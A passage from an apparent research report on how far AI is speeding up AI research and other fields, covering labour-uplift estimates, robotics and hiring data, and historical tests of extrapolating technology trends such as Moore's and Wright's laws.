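Whether AI caused the improvement is a separate question. OpenAI's staff credited Codex with helping to find key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. But in its own post, the company described an avalanche of AI-made pretraining advances as something that could conceivably begin in 2027.

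### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, estimated how much more. The estimate is based on the assumption that AI has roughly doubled overall progress, which is METR's rounded figure with nearly all of the acceleration credited to AI.

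Cotra then assumes that progress means growth in effective compute, and that researchers speed up only the part that comes from better algorithms. Suppose that part normally contributes a share s of the growth. To make the total m times as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve

1 + (m − 1) / s

times as fast. For a doubling, this is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra also arrives at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2–3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

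Cotra next assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, with σ equal to 1, so that research output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays on its previous trend, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. This step is the most fragile. The table shows the labour uplift for different starting figures if algorithms contribute half of progress, first with Cotra's σ and then with 0.61, the value Tadepalli used for splitting research tasks between people and AI.

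| Speed-up of overall progress from AI | Speed-up of algorithms | Labour uplift, σ = 1 | Labour uplift, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (80% of METR's lower figure) | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 times (80% of METR's main figure) | 2.4 times | 5.8 | 21 |
| 2 times (Cotra's starting point) | 3 times | 9 | impossible |

Even unlimited labour would not be enough in the last cell, because at that σ the shortage of experiments limits research output to just under three times its old level. So either σ is higher than 0.61, or AI has less than doubled the pace of research.

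Cotra's last assumption is that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace grows every month. This raises the estimate from 4–9 times the old level of labour to "maybe" ten times. We can check this increase with the equation for research progress. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, r is 1.89 (the estimate for language models), and researchers don't get in one another's way. After six months at double the normal pace, the labour needed rises from 4 times the old level to about 7 times. At triple the pace, it rises from 9 times to about 29 times. Ten is therefore a fairly cautious figure if the earlier steps in the estimate are right.

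A tenfold uplift in this sense would also be extraordinary. It means much more than having ten times the staff, because people get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same standard in April 2026. By that standard, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and staff who did four hours' work in every hour. The paper concluded that even this was very unlikely at the time.

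Anthropic's count of the work Claude leads also makes a tenfold speedup hard to picture. Even if the 26% that Claude led in August had taken no human time at all, researchers would have had to do the other 74% at 7.4 times their old speed. Claude's share has probably risen since, and AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, but it would have to help a lot to speed up the rest of the work that much.

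Cotra observes that a tenfold figure is surprisingly close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report. This agreement adds little support for the tenfold figure, because people judge their own speed so badly. An uplift of 2 to 6 times fits METR's measurements about as well as one of 10, since the team would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3.

### Will the speed-up compound?

Cotra expects by default that researchers will speed up further as AI improves, which will improve AI sooner, and that naively extrapolating this gives superintelligence within a year. How realistic that is depends on how quickly the pace itself rises. For illustration, Anthropic now makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace in six months. If the pace doubled again with every further year's worth, the next would take three months and the one after that six weeks, so six years' worth would take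 just under twelve months. If the pace doubled only with every two years' worth, the same progress would take 21 months. If it never rose again, it would take three years.

METR's data hardly distinguish these cases. The estimate for the period since October 2025 assumes a single, steady pace, and one year of noisy scores can't show whether that pace is rising. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models is in the direction expected from compounding, but well within the error. AI's contribution could also be growing while the total speed-up stays steady. This would happen if hiring and better training methods caused much of the speed-up in late 2025 and AI caused most of it a year later.

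The extrapolation, which Cotra rightly calls naive, makes two further assumptions. The first is that no bottleneck will slow progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. The second is that rapid gains on well-specified tasks will carry over to everything a superintelligence would have to do, including the open-ended judgement at which agents have so far been weak. METR's assessment contains little about this second assumption.

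In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a co-author of Forethought's report on the feedback loop, updated strongly towards an early date for automation in response to METR's assessment. AI was already better at research than he had realised, and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion after automation.

Davidson divides the loop into three stages. First, better AI has to add research labour. He thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large rise in labour. Second, the extra labour has to produce more research even though compute for experiments is not growing any faster. If labour has doubled the pace without running short of experiments, the strictest views about bottlenecks are wrong. But a shortage could still set in at a higher level, and progress could still depend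 on algorithms that work only in ever larger models. Third, more research has to yield better AI. He updated slightly on this stage, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came more easily than he had expected.

He thinks people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should still update their views. If extra labour was not responsible, the same research effort must have produced more progress than before, which makes the last stage look stronger. That inference is weaker if nostalgebraist is right, because a new training method can raise the pace once, or for a year or two, without making later improvements easier to find, and the feedback loop depends on those later improvements.

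Davidson is still unsure whether an explosion will happen, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI R&D to make progress two to three times as fast.

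## Do the forecasts carry over to engineering and science outside the AI companies?

The previous section's evidence of faster research comes from companies that build AI, whose work is unusually easy to automate. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and a researcher often learns within hours or days whether a change has helped. These companies also build the tools their researchers use. If agents keep failing at some step, the company can train its next model on that step, and its staff can use the new model before anyone else. A programmer at a bank has some of these advantages, but a civil engineer has almost none.

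A forecast that AI will do all AI R&D by 2028 doesn't automatically extend to other work. Each field needs a forecast based on its own trend. Outside the AI companies, that forecast also has to account for how long employers take to adopt what AI can already do.

### How horizons differ between fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. The time horizons it measured are long out of date, but the differences between fields are still informative.

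| Field, as of July 2025 | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not given | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | – |

A slow trend delays progress more than a low starting level does. If AI's time horizons in some field are 50 times shorter than in programming but also double every four months, the field is 5.6 doublings, or about two years, behind. If they double every 20 months, as Tesla's self-driving horizon did, going from one hour to a work-month takes 12 years instead of two and a half. The Tesla figure may not represent self-driving in general, since METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead.

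METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But it could only examine fields that had benchmarks, and those benchmarks mostly left out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more occupations. It used more than 6,000 tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations, limited to those that AI could help with in writing. Experienced workers judged the answers of 41 models, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all the models, the success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation,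 maintenance and repair, where the tasks covered only the written part of the job.

Doubling a task's length raised the models' odds of failure by only about 8%. METR had set aside benchmarks where the increase was below 28% for most models, because length is then too weak a guide to difficulty. By that rule, these occupations have no meaningful time horizon. Mertens and colleagues still calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's latest figure for software. Yet the success rate would rise by only 8–10 percentage points a year at that pace. A doubling time alone therefore doesn't show whether AI will take over a field suddenly or improve gradually.

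If the trend continues, models will succeed at 88–97% of these tasks by 2030. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, so an employer who needs 99% success on the 90-minute tasks would have to wait until the second half of the 2030s. But the data only cover models up to autumn 2025, and if progress has sped up since then, both dates would be earlier.

### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

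Ordinary software engineering is the work outside AI companies that most resembles AI R&D. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest software engineering jobs that agents have done there. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and in 2026 he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days by supervising Claude. He estimated that a small team would have needed a full year, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* He had ruled out a year-long rewrite because users would have gained nothing in the meantime. So in this case AI did work that no engineer would otherwise have done.

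Claude wrote most of the new code. Sumner decided that Bun's crashes justified a rewrite, chose the language and designed the process. The process included trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers look for reasons to reject the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". According to a note by Sumner, reposted on bubbles.town, the new version passed Bun's existing tests and kept the same architecture. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Sumner said that "barely anyone noticed" the switch. Willison found signs of the new version in his own installation.

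A translation suits agents well because the old program defines what the new one has to do, and existing tests can check whether it does. Much of the work probably splits into pieces that agents can do in parallel, so it isn't a year-long task in METR's sense. Where the tests are less complete, people have to read the code. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Bun is only partly an outside case, since Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and Sumner used a version of Claude that the public didn't yet have.

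### Fewer junior hires, few layoffs

If AI were taking over software engineering in general, employers should need fewer engineers. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is misleading, because early adopters were already hiring more. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) avoids this problem by using the timing of GitHub contract reviews at 5,414 firms that kept their code on the platform. The review schedules were set before GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, existed. Firms with an early review tended to adopt Copilot early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

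Among the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of technical staff was 29% lower a year later, at about 39 people a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. The firms didn't lay off more people, and their total technical staff didn't measurably change. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so they don't show the effect of agents that work alone for hours.

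National figures point the same way. *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto, found that the number of American coders was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, even after allowing for slower growth in the industries that employ them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index showing that employment of developers aged 22–25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6–12%.

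AI probably explains only part of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of it to a slump across the whole occupation. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study that found no systematic difference in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI.

There is less evidence from late 2026, when agents were much better. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software job listings were up 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. A month later, Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) found that demand for engineers had stalled. Neither report suggests that employers have begun to do without engineers.

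Companies often blame layoffs on AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, give good reasons to distrust these claims. In New York, the form that employers must file before mass layoffs includes a box for AI. By late May 2026, one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use.

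Hiring is the best available indicator, though a firm may also hire fewer people because it expects AI to improve. The evidence on productivity is weaker because METR's randomised trial from early 2025 is out of date and METR couldn't reliably repeat it with newer tools.

### Work that has to wait for a physical test

Engineers who design physical products often can't learn quickly whether a design works. Suppose a company needs an alloy for a part that has to survive 10,000 hours of heat. The test alone takes nearly 14 months. If designing the alloy takes another 14 months, an AI that designs it in a day only halves the length of the project. Slow experiments limit AI research in the same way. AI could help by choosing better candidates or predicting the result from a shorter test, but a regulator may still require the full test, and somebody has to accept liability if the part fails.

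To run experiments without people, AI would also have to control robots. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) rates 44 robot-control systems on one scale, based on how they performed in simulation. Since late 2022, the odds that a new system succeeds at a given task have doubled every 8.5 months on average. The best system has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as before. GPT-6 Astra, a general model with no training on robots, came sixth.

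Real robots are harder to control. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general models operate a pair of robot arms on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The models' best scores doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. The strongest model scored 45–48%, mostly for partly completing tasks within the 40 actions allowed. In 180 attempts at standing up two fallen bottles, the models got one upright six times and never both. Leet and colleagues also describe a test of GPT-6 Astra on real arms by another team, who stopped it after 33 trials because the model's commands had damaged the hardware.

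Such a short doubling time is weak evidence about the coming years. The trend would reach the maximum score of 100% in about two months, and four months of data may reflect only a brief burst of progress. The results do weaken the assumption that physical work is safe from AI for decades, since general models are improving at it without special training.

### Where discoveries have sped up

If AI were already speeding up science and engineering, discoveries should be arriving faster. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speedup in public records.

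The increase was sharpest in computer security. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 disclosed vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% over the previous six months, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Some of the extra discoveries may therefore matter little, although attackers often take months to exploit a flaw.

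METR considered an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. AI had helped solve three problems on well-known lists in 2026, and the number of combinatorics papers posted each month had roughly doubled between January and July. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, in September, so the case for an acceleration in mathematics is much stronger now.

METR found no clear acceleration in seven records of progress on algorithms. One record was from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI was credited with five contributions there, which made up a fairly small share of the total gain. Another was for the chess program Stockfish, which has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no gain credited to AI.

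METR found this puzzling. It is also a problem for Patel's argument that AI research is mainly a search for measurable gains, because these contests are such searches. METR's possible explanations include secrecy and differences in how much people spend on AI in each field. AI companies may well keep their best algorithms secret, and Anthropic has limited the help that its public model Fable 5 gives with developing leading AI models. But neither can explain why Stockfish hasn't improved faster. Spending may explain more, since companies have paid heavily to find security flaws and hardly anyone pays for a better chess program. These records also stop in August, before AI produced a series of results in the theory of algorithms.

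Chemistry, biology and most of physics have no such records. METR notes that scientists in these fields judge one another's work by its quality, which no single number can measure, and that problems with a numerical score tend to be easy to check. AI is therefore most likely to speed up research in the fields where outsiders can measure the change.

### Being able to do the job, and having it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that getting employers to adopt an AI that can do an engineer's work takes far longer than building it. They separate invention (a better language model), innovation (a useful product built on it) and diffusion (its spread through the economy). A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, explains these stages using the example of a research tool for law firms. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to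 come decades after the technical ability, according to a summary by Velikov.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this argument to software in their 2026 essay. They say engineers decide what to build, build it, and deliver something that works for its users. In their view, AI reduces the work of building, but better models alone won't remove the other two parts. Sumner's role in the Bun rewrite fits this description. But deciding what to build is partly a matter of judgement, and AI is getting better at judgement, so the evidence doesn't justify ruling out that better models alone could remove that part. Their argument is stronger for delivery, because a customer who wants a person to be accountable for the product may still want one however good the model is.

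The usual reply is that AI workers would spread faster than earlier tools did. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to rebuild its floor and retrain its staff. An AI that can do a whole remote job could use the same email, documents and code as the person it replaced, and do much of the work of fitting itself into the company. A company could start thousands of copies at once, and new firms could use AI from the beginning and undercut firms that adopt it more slowly.

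Chatbot adoption gives this reply some support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use it weekly. But many use it lightly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of respondents used generative AI by May 2026, but only a quarter of those users used it daily. Employers have also overestimated how much AI would shrink their workforces in the short term. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, cite McKinsey surveys in which 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and 14% said a year later that it had. None of this tests the reply directly, because nobody has yet sold an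 AI that can do a whole engineering job.

The exponential argument gives only the date at which AI will reach a certain ability. It does not account for contracts, liability or what customers want. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to a horizon of one work-year, calls its dates "not a forecast of product replacement". METR itself answers "No" to the question of whether an 8-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs. As Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* pointed out, AI still could not do many tasks that take people only minutes, even when its measured horizon was much longer.

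Copilot's adoption gives a rough idea of the delay. Firms needed little more than a new licence to use it, and those that Raymond and Dillon studied were already GitHub customers. It still took two and a half years to reach 62% of them, because each purchase had to pass legal and security reviews. If an AI that could replace a software engineer arrived in mid-2028 and spread at the same rate, it would reach 62% of firms around the end of 2030. Firms might adopt it faster than Copilot because it would be much more valuable, or more slowly because it would be much riskier. An AI company would avoid most of this delay, because it can use its own model before releasing it.

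## How well has extrapolating trends worked for other technologies?

Every forecast of when AI will automate research assumes that some trend will continue until then. People have made the same assumption about aircraft, computer chips and solar panels, and enough time has passed to check how often they were right. Most of the careful tests of such forecasts use prices, because companies and governments have recorded them for decades.

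### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. A forecast of this kind depends only on the date, not on how much effort anyone puts in.

In Wright's law, the input is production. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed in 1936 that the cost of a unit depends on how many units manufacturers have already made:

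cost of a unit = c × N^(−w),

where N is the total made so far, c is the cost of the first one, and w sets how quickly the cost falls. If w is 0.32, each doubling of N cuts the cost by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A plane that costs $100,000 when the factory has made 100 of them costs $80,000 after 200, $64,000 after 400 and $51,000 after 800. At a steady 100 planes a year, those three doublings take one, two and four years, so the cost falls more and more slowly. But if output grows fast enough for the total to double every two years, the cost falls by 20% every two years, exactly as under Moore's law.

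According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Wright's law has since fitted many other cases, including the cost of Ford's Model T.

Like Moore's law, METR's trend line makes forecasts from dates alone, in this case the dates when models were released. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which time horizons grow more slowly when compute does, resembles Wright's law, with compute in place of the number of aeroplanes built. The two approaches agree as long as compute keeps growing at its past rate.

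### Tests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best and Moore's was close behind. The two performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

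Nagy and colleagues tested a law that combined Moore's law and Wright's law. It fit past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from their final comparison. This is a reason to be wary of complicated curves fitted to METR's few data points, whether the curves bend up or down.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's law. When one was far off, the other was usually off in the same direction, so their agreement adds little confidence. Trends in AI compute, benchmark scores and time horizons could easily fail together too, because they all depend on the same investment. Sarma and colleagues nonetheless treat them as independent, and suggest that AI forecasters can gain confidence when they converge.

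Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

this year's log cost = last year's log cost + μ + noise.

Here μ is the average yearly change, and K is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the noise. When a forecaster fits an ordinary trend line, a bad year is a temporary departure and the cost should return to the line. In a random walk, a bad year shifts every later year too. If the forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

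K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future noise, which accumulates. The second comes from error in the estimated growth rate, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. A longer record of past data shrinks only the second term.

Farmer and Lafond tested this formula against more than 6,000 forecasts of past prices for 53 technologies, each based on six years of prices and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The forecasts were not significantly biased towards optimism or pessimism for the first 11 years. Further ahead, progress tended to be slower than forecast.

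For other technologies, longer records gave better forecasts. By that standard, METR's doubling time of 196 days, measured since 2019, is a safer guide than the 89 days measured since 2024. AI may be an exception, since the shorter record gave the better forecast for 2026.

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) applied a version of Wright's law with error bands to four energy technologies in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. The forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, were less accurate because the record was short and volatile. All these hindcasts used actual production figures, which a forecaster at the time would have had to predict. Similarly, anyone who forecasts AI progress from compute has to predict compute.

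### How far ahead a short record reaches

In Farmer and Lafond's formula, forecast error comes from random yearly changes and from uncertainty about the underlying growth rate. The two sources are equal when the forecast horizon (τ) equals the number of years of data (m). Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more. Three years of data therefore support a forecast of about three years.

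METR's record contains about seven yearly changes since 2019, and the faster trend that began in 2023 covers only about three of them. For illustration, the table assumes that the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year on average (once every 131 days) and that K is one doubling, which would make time horizons steadier, relative to their growth, than transistor prices have been. It shows how many times longer or shorter than forecast the horizon could be, using a 95% range.

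| Years ahead | 3 yearly changes | 7 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 14 |
| 5 | 160 | 58 | 35 |

The central forecast starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and reaches one work-year at the end of November 2028. With three yearly changes, the 95% range for reaching one work-year runs from January 2028 to spring 2031. If the squared errors are twice as large, as they were for costs, the range runs from autumn 2027 to 2033. Both ranges extend much further after the central date than before it because, when growth is slow, the horizon also takes longer to make up any shortfall.

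Even these ranges assume that the forecaster knows K. If K must be estimated from the same short record, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated noise, grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is infinite for three yearly changes (m = 3). Testing more models from the same three years would improve the estimate of the noise but would barely improve the estimate of the growth rate, which in this model depends only on the first and last points.

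Forecasts that assume a trend's shape have much narrower ranges. Moss's straight-line forecast in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gave a 95% probability that AI would reach a one-month horizon between March 2028 and May 2029. METR's November figures point to July 2027, before that range begins, although they come from different tasks.

### From prices to abilities

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI, because a price has a much clearer meaning than a measure of ability. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same product in 1980 as in 2020. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that many technologies lack such a stable unit, citing television sets, whose quality rose dramatically. Time horizons are even harder to treat as a stable unit. Nguyen and Fithian contrast METR's chart with Moore's law because the chart shows a statistical estimate instead of a physical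 quantity.

AI developers can also aim at a benchmark directly, which could raise a model's score without improving its other abilities as much. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, and mention test questions that end up in training data. By contrast, a manufacturer trying to cut the cost of a solar panel still has to make a panel that works.

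Price forecasts also have a natural target. Buyers have a reason to switch to solar power if it becomes cheaper than the alternatives, and Farmer and Lafond could calculate the probability that it would be cheaper by a given year. Forecasters have no comparable figure for the time horizon at which an AI company would prefer AI to its researchers.

Still, one simple model worked for milk, plastics, transistors and DNA sequencing, which have little in common. That gives some reason to expect other measures of progress, including measures of ability, to behave similarly. But in these data, technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its cost fell by a bit more than half each year on average, with noise about as large as the trend. Time horizons have grown faster than that, so if they follow the same pattern, the ranges above are too narrow.

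### Trends that lasted

Transistors are the best-known success. In the data that Farmer and Lafond used, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years, to roughly a hundred-millionth of the starting price. Chip makers kept up the pace only by putting far more effort into research.

Solar power is a more useful case because official forecasters kept expecting its cost to fall more slowly. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine teams of energy modellers had made of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none of the projections reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% under the average projection.

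The teams called these figures projections and intended them as scenarios for comparing climate policies. But they also made their models pessimistic by setting "floor costs", below which the price of solar could never fall. The real price repeatedly fell below those floors, and Way and colleagues knew of no evidence for them. A 2010 forecast for 2020 that used Wright's law was far more accurate. Even assuming that prices would keep falling about 10% a year, the long-run trend, would have been too cautious, though much closer than the projections.

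The modellers were right that the cost couldn't keep falling at the same rate forever, but they had no good way to tell when the decline would slow. People who expect AI's growth to level off have the same problem. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found biases in the standard methods for estimating such curves.

Trend extrapolation did badly at forecasting how much solar power would be used. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth in its use, and found that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. It will fall far short of that, since electricity from all sources makes up only about a fifth of the energy consumers use worldwide. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Raising solar's share of energy that far also requires building power lines and replacing petrol cars, so the price of panels could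 stay on trend even though solar's share did not.

### Trends that broke

Processor clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs each second, grew for decades along with the number of transistors. Intel's 8086 ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Speed had doubled every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would now run at about 1,000 gigahertz. The fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz. Growth slowed because shrinking transistors no longer saved enough power to keep faster chips from overheating.

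Transistor counts kept rising anyway. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, and programs that could divide up their work continued to get faster. Someone extending the clock-speed trend would have been badly wrong about clock speed but much less wrong about what computers could do. METR's time horizon might be similar. If models stopped getting better at single long tasks, companies could still gain a lot from running many agents on shorter ones.

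Aircraft speed stopped growing for economic reasons. A Ford Trimotor cruised at about 100 miles an hour in the late 1920s, and a Boeing 707 at nearly 600 in 1958. Airliners today are no faster. Faster passenger flight was physically possible, and Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But flying that fast uses much more fuel, and too few passengers would pay for it. Airlines wanted cheaper seats, so manufacturers cut the cost per seat instead.

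Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity generally rose by a factor of two or three, while for several decades experts' forecasts of American costs were too low by about a factor of three. Past costs would have been a better basis for forecasts than expert opinion. The trend in construction, however, did not last. In the 1970s nuclear energy was growing about as fast as solar and wind have grown recently, according to Way and colleagues, and then it levelled off.

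### What made the difference

The most convincing predictions of a limit came from studying a technology's parts, as with coal-fired electricity. Fuel was about 40% of its cost when Farmer and Lafond wrote, and coal cost about as much as it had in 1890, adjusted for inflation. Power stations turned about a third of the coal's energy into electricity, so even doubling that share would only have halved the fuel cost. A forecaster could calculate this limit before costs reached it, whereas the floor costs for solar weren't based on any such calculation.

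For AI, the limits on chip production and spending are more like the coal example, while an assumed maximum time horizon is more like the solar floors.

Growing investment also sustained the successful trends. Under Wright's law, costs fall more slowly once production stops growing quickly, and Way and colleagues expect this to happen to any technology as its market fills up. While a market is growing, lower costs can lead to new uses, which pay for further improvement. This didn't happen with faster airliners because passengers had limited interest in speed. Demand for AI is growing faster than supply, so for now chips and solar panels are a better comparison than airliners. But an AI company has to pay for much of its computing power before it knows what customers will spend, so investment could slow even if the technology kept improving.

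None of these explanations is a tested rule, because it is easy to explain why a trend broke after the fact. Engineers foresaw the overheating problem only a few years ahead, and many of them still expected faster chips.

### The trends nobody remembers

A list of well-known trends makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Moore's law is famous because it lasted, and a trend that stops after six years rarely gets a name. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* warns that the old predictions people cite are unrepresentative too, because people tend to pick those that were spectacularly right or wrong.

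The statistical tests reduce this bias but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power and petrol, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this from the whole record, which a forecaster halfway through the period could not have seen. The database is also unusual because about four fifths of its technologies improved significantly, whereas Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. People probably collect long price records mainly for products whose prices change substantially.

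This doesn't mean that AI's trend is likely to stop. Time horizons have already doubled more than a dozen times, so the fair comparison is with other technologies that had improved as much, not with technologies in general. That comparison would have to include technologies that stopped improving soon afterwards, which are the hardest to find.

### How forecasts of inventions have scored

Most predictions about technology are claims that an invention will exist, or that people will use it in a certain way, by a given year, rather than extensions of a measured trend. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Technical experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

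*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed a 1967 list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener thought very likely by 2000. Eight experts used a five-point scale to rate how well each forecast had held up. The forecast that businesses would use computers scored very well, and the one about human hibernation scored very badly.

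The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technology as a whole improves exponentially, published many predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 108 of them himself and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the book's predictions into 172 statements and had two groups of volunteers rate them.

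| Predictions | Rated by | Share rated correct |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | under half |
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | Albright's eight experts | about 45% |
| The computing and communication part of that list | Albright's eight experts | about 80% |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Kurzweil | 94% |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% |
| Kurzweil's for 2009 | Armstrong's second group | 30% |

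The last three rows show how much the result depends on the scoring. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years but told the nine volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. Splitting the text into separate predictions also affected the score. Kurzweil had predicted that long-distance travel would use "intelligent roads" while local roads stayed conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the failed prediction also added an easy success to the count. Predictions that depend on the same trend, such as faster chips, are also likely to be right or wrong together. Kurzweil's longer-range predictions did worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) found more than half of his predictions for that year strongly wrong.

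A success rate also means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations. The forecasters' confidence is easier to judge. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the items, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

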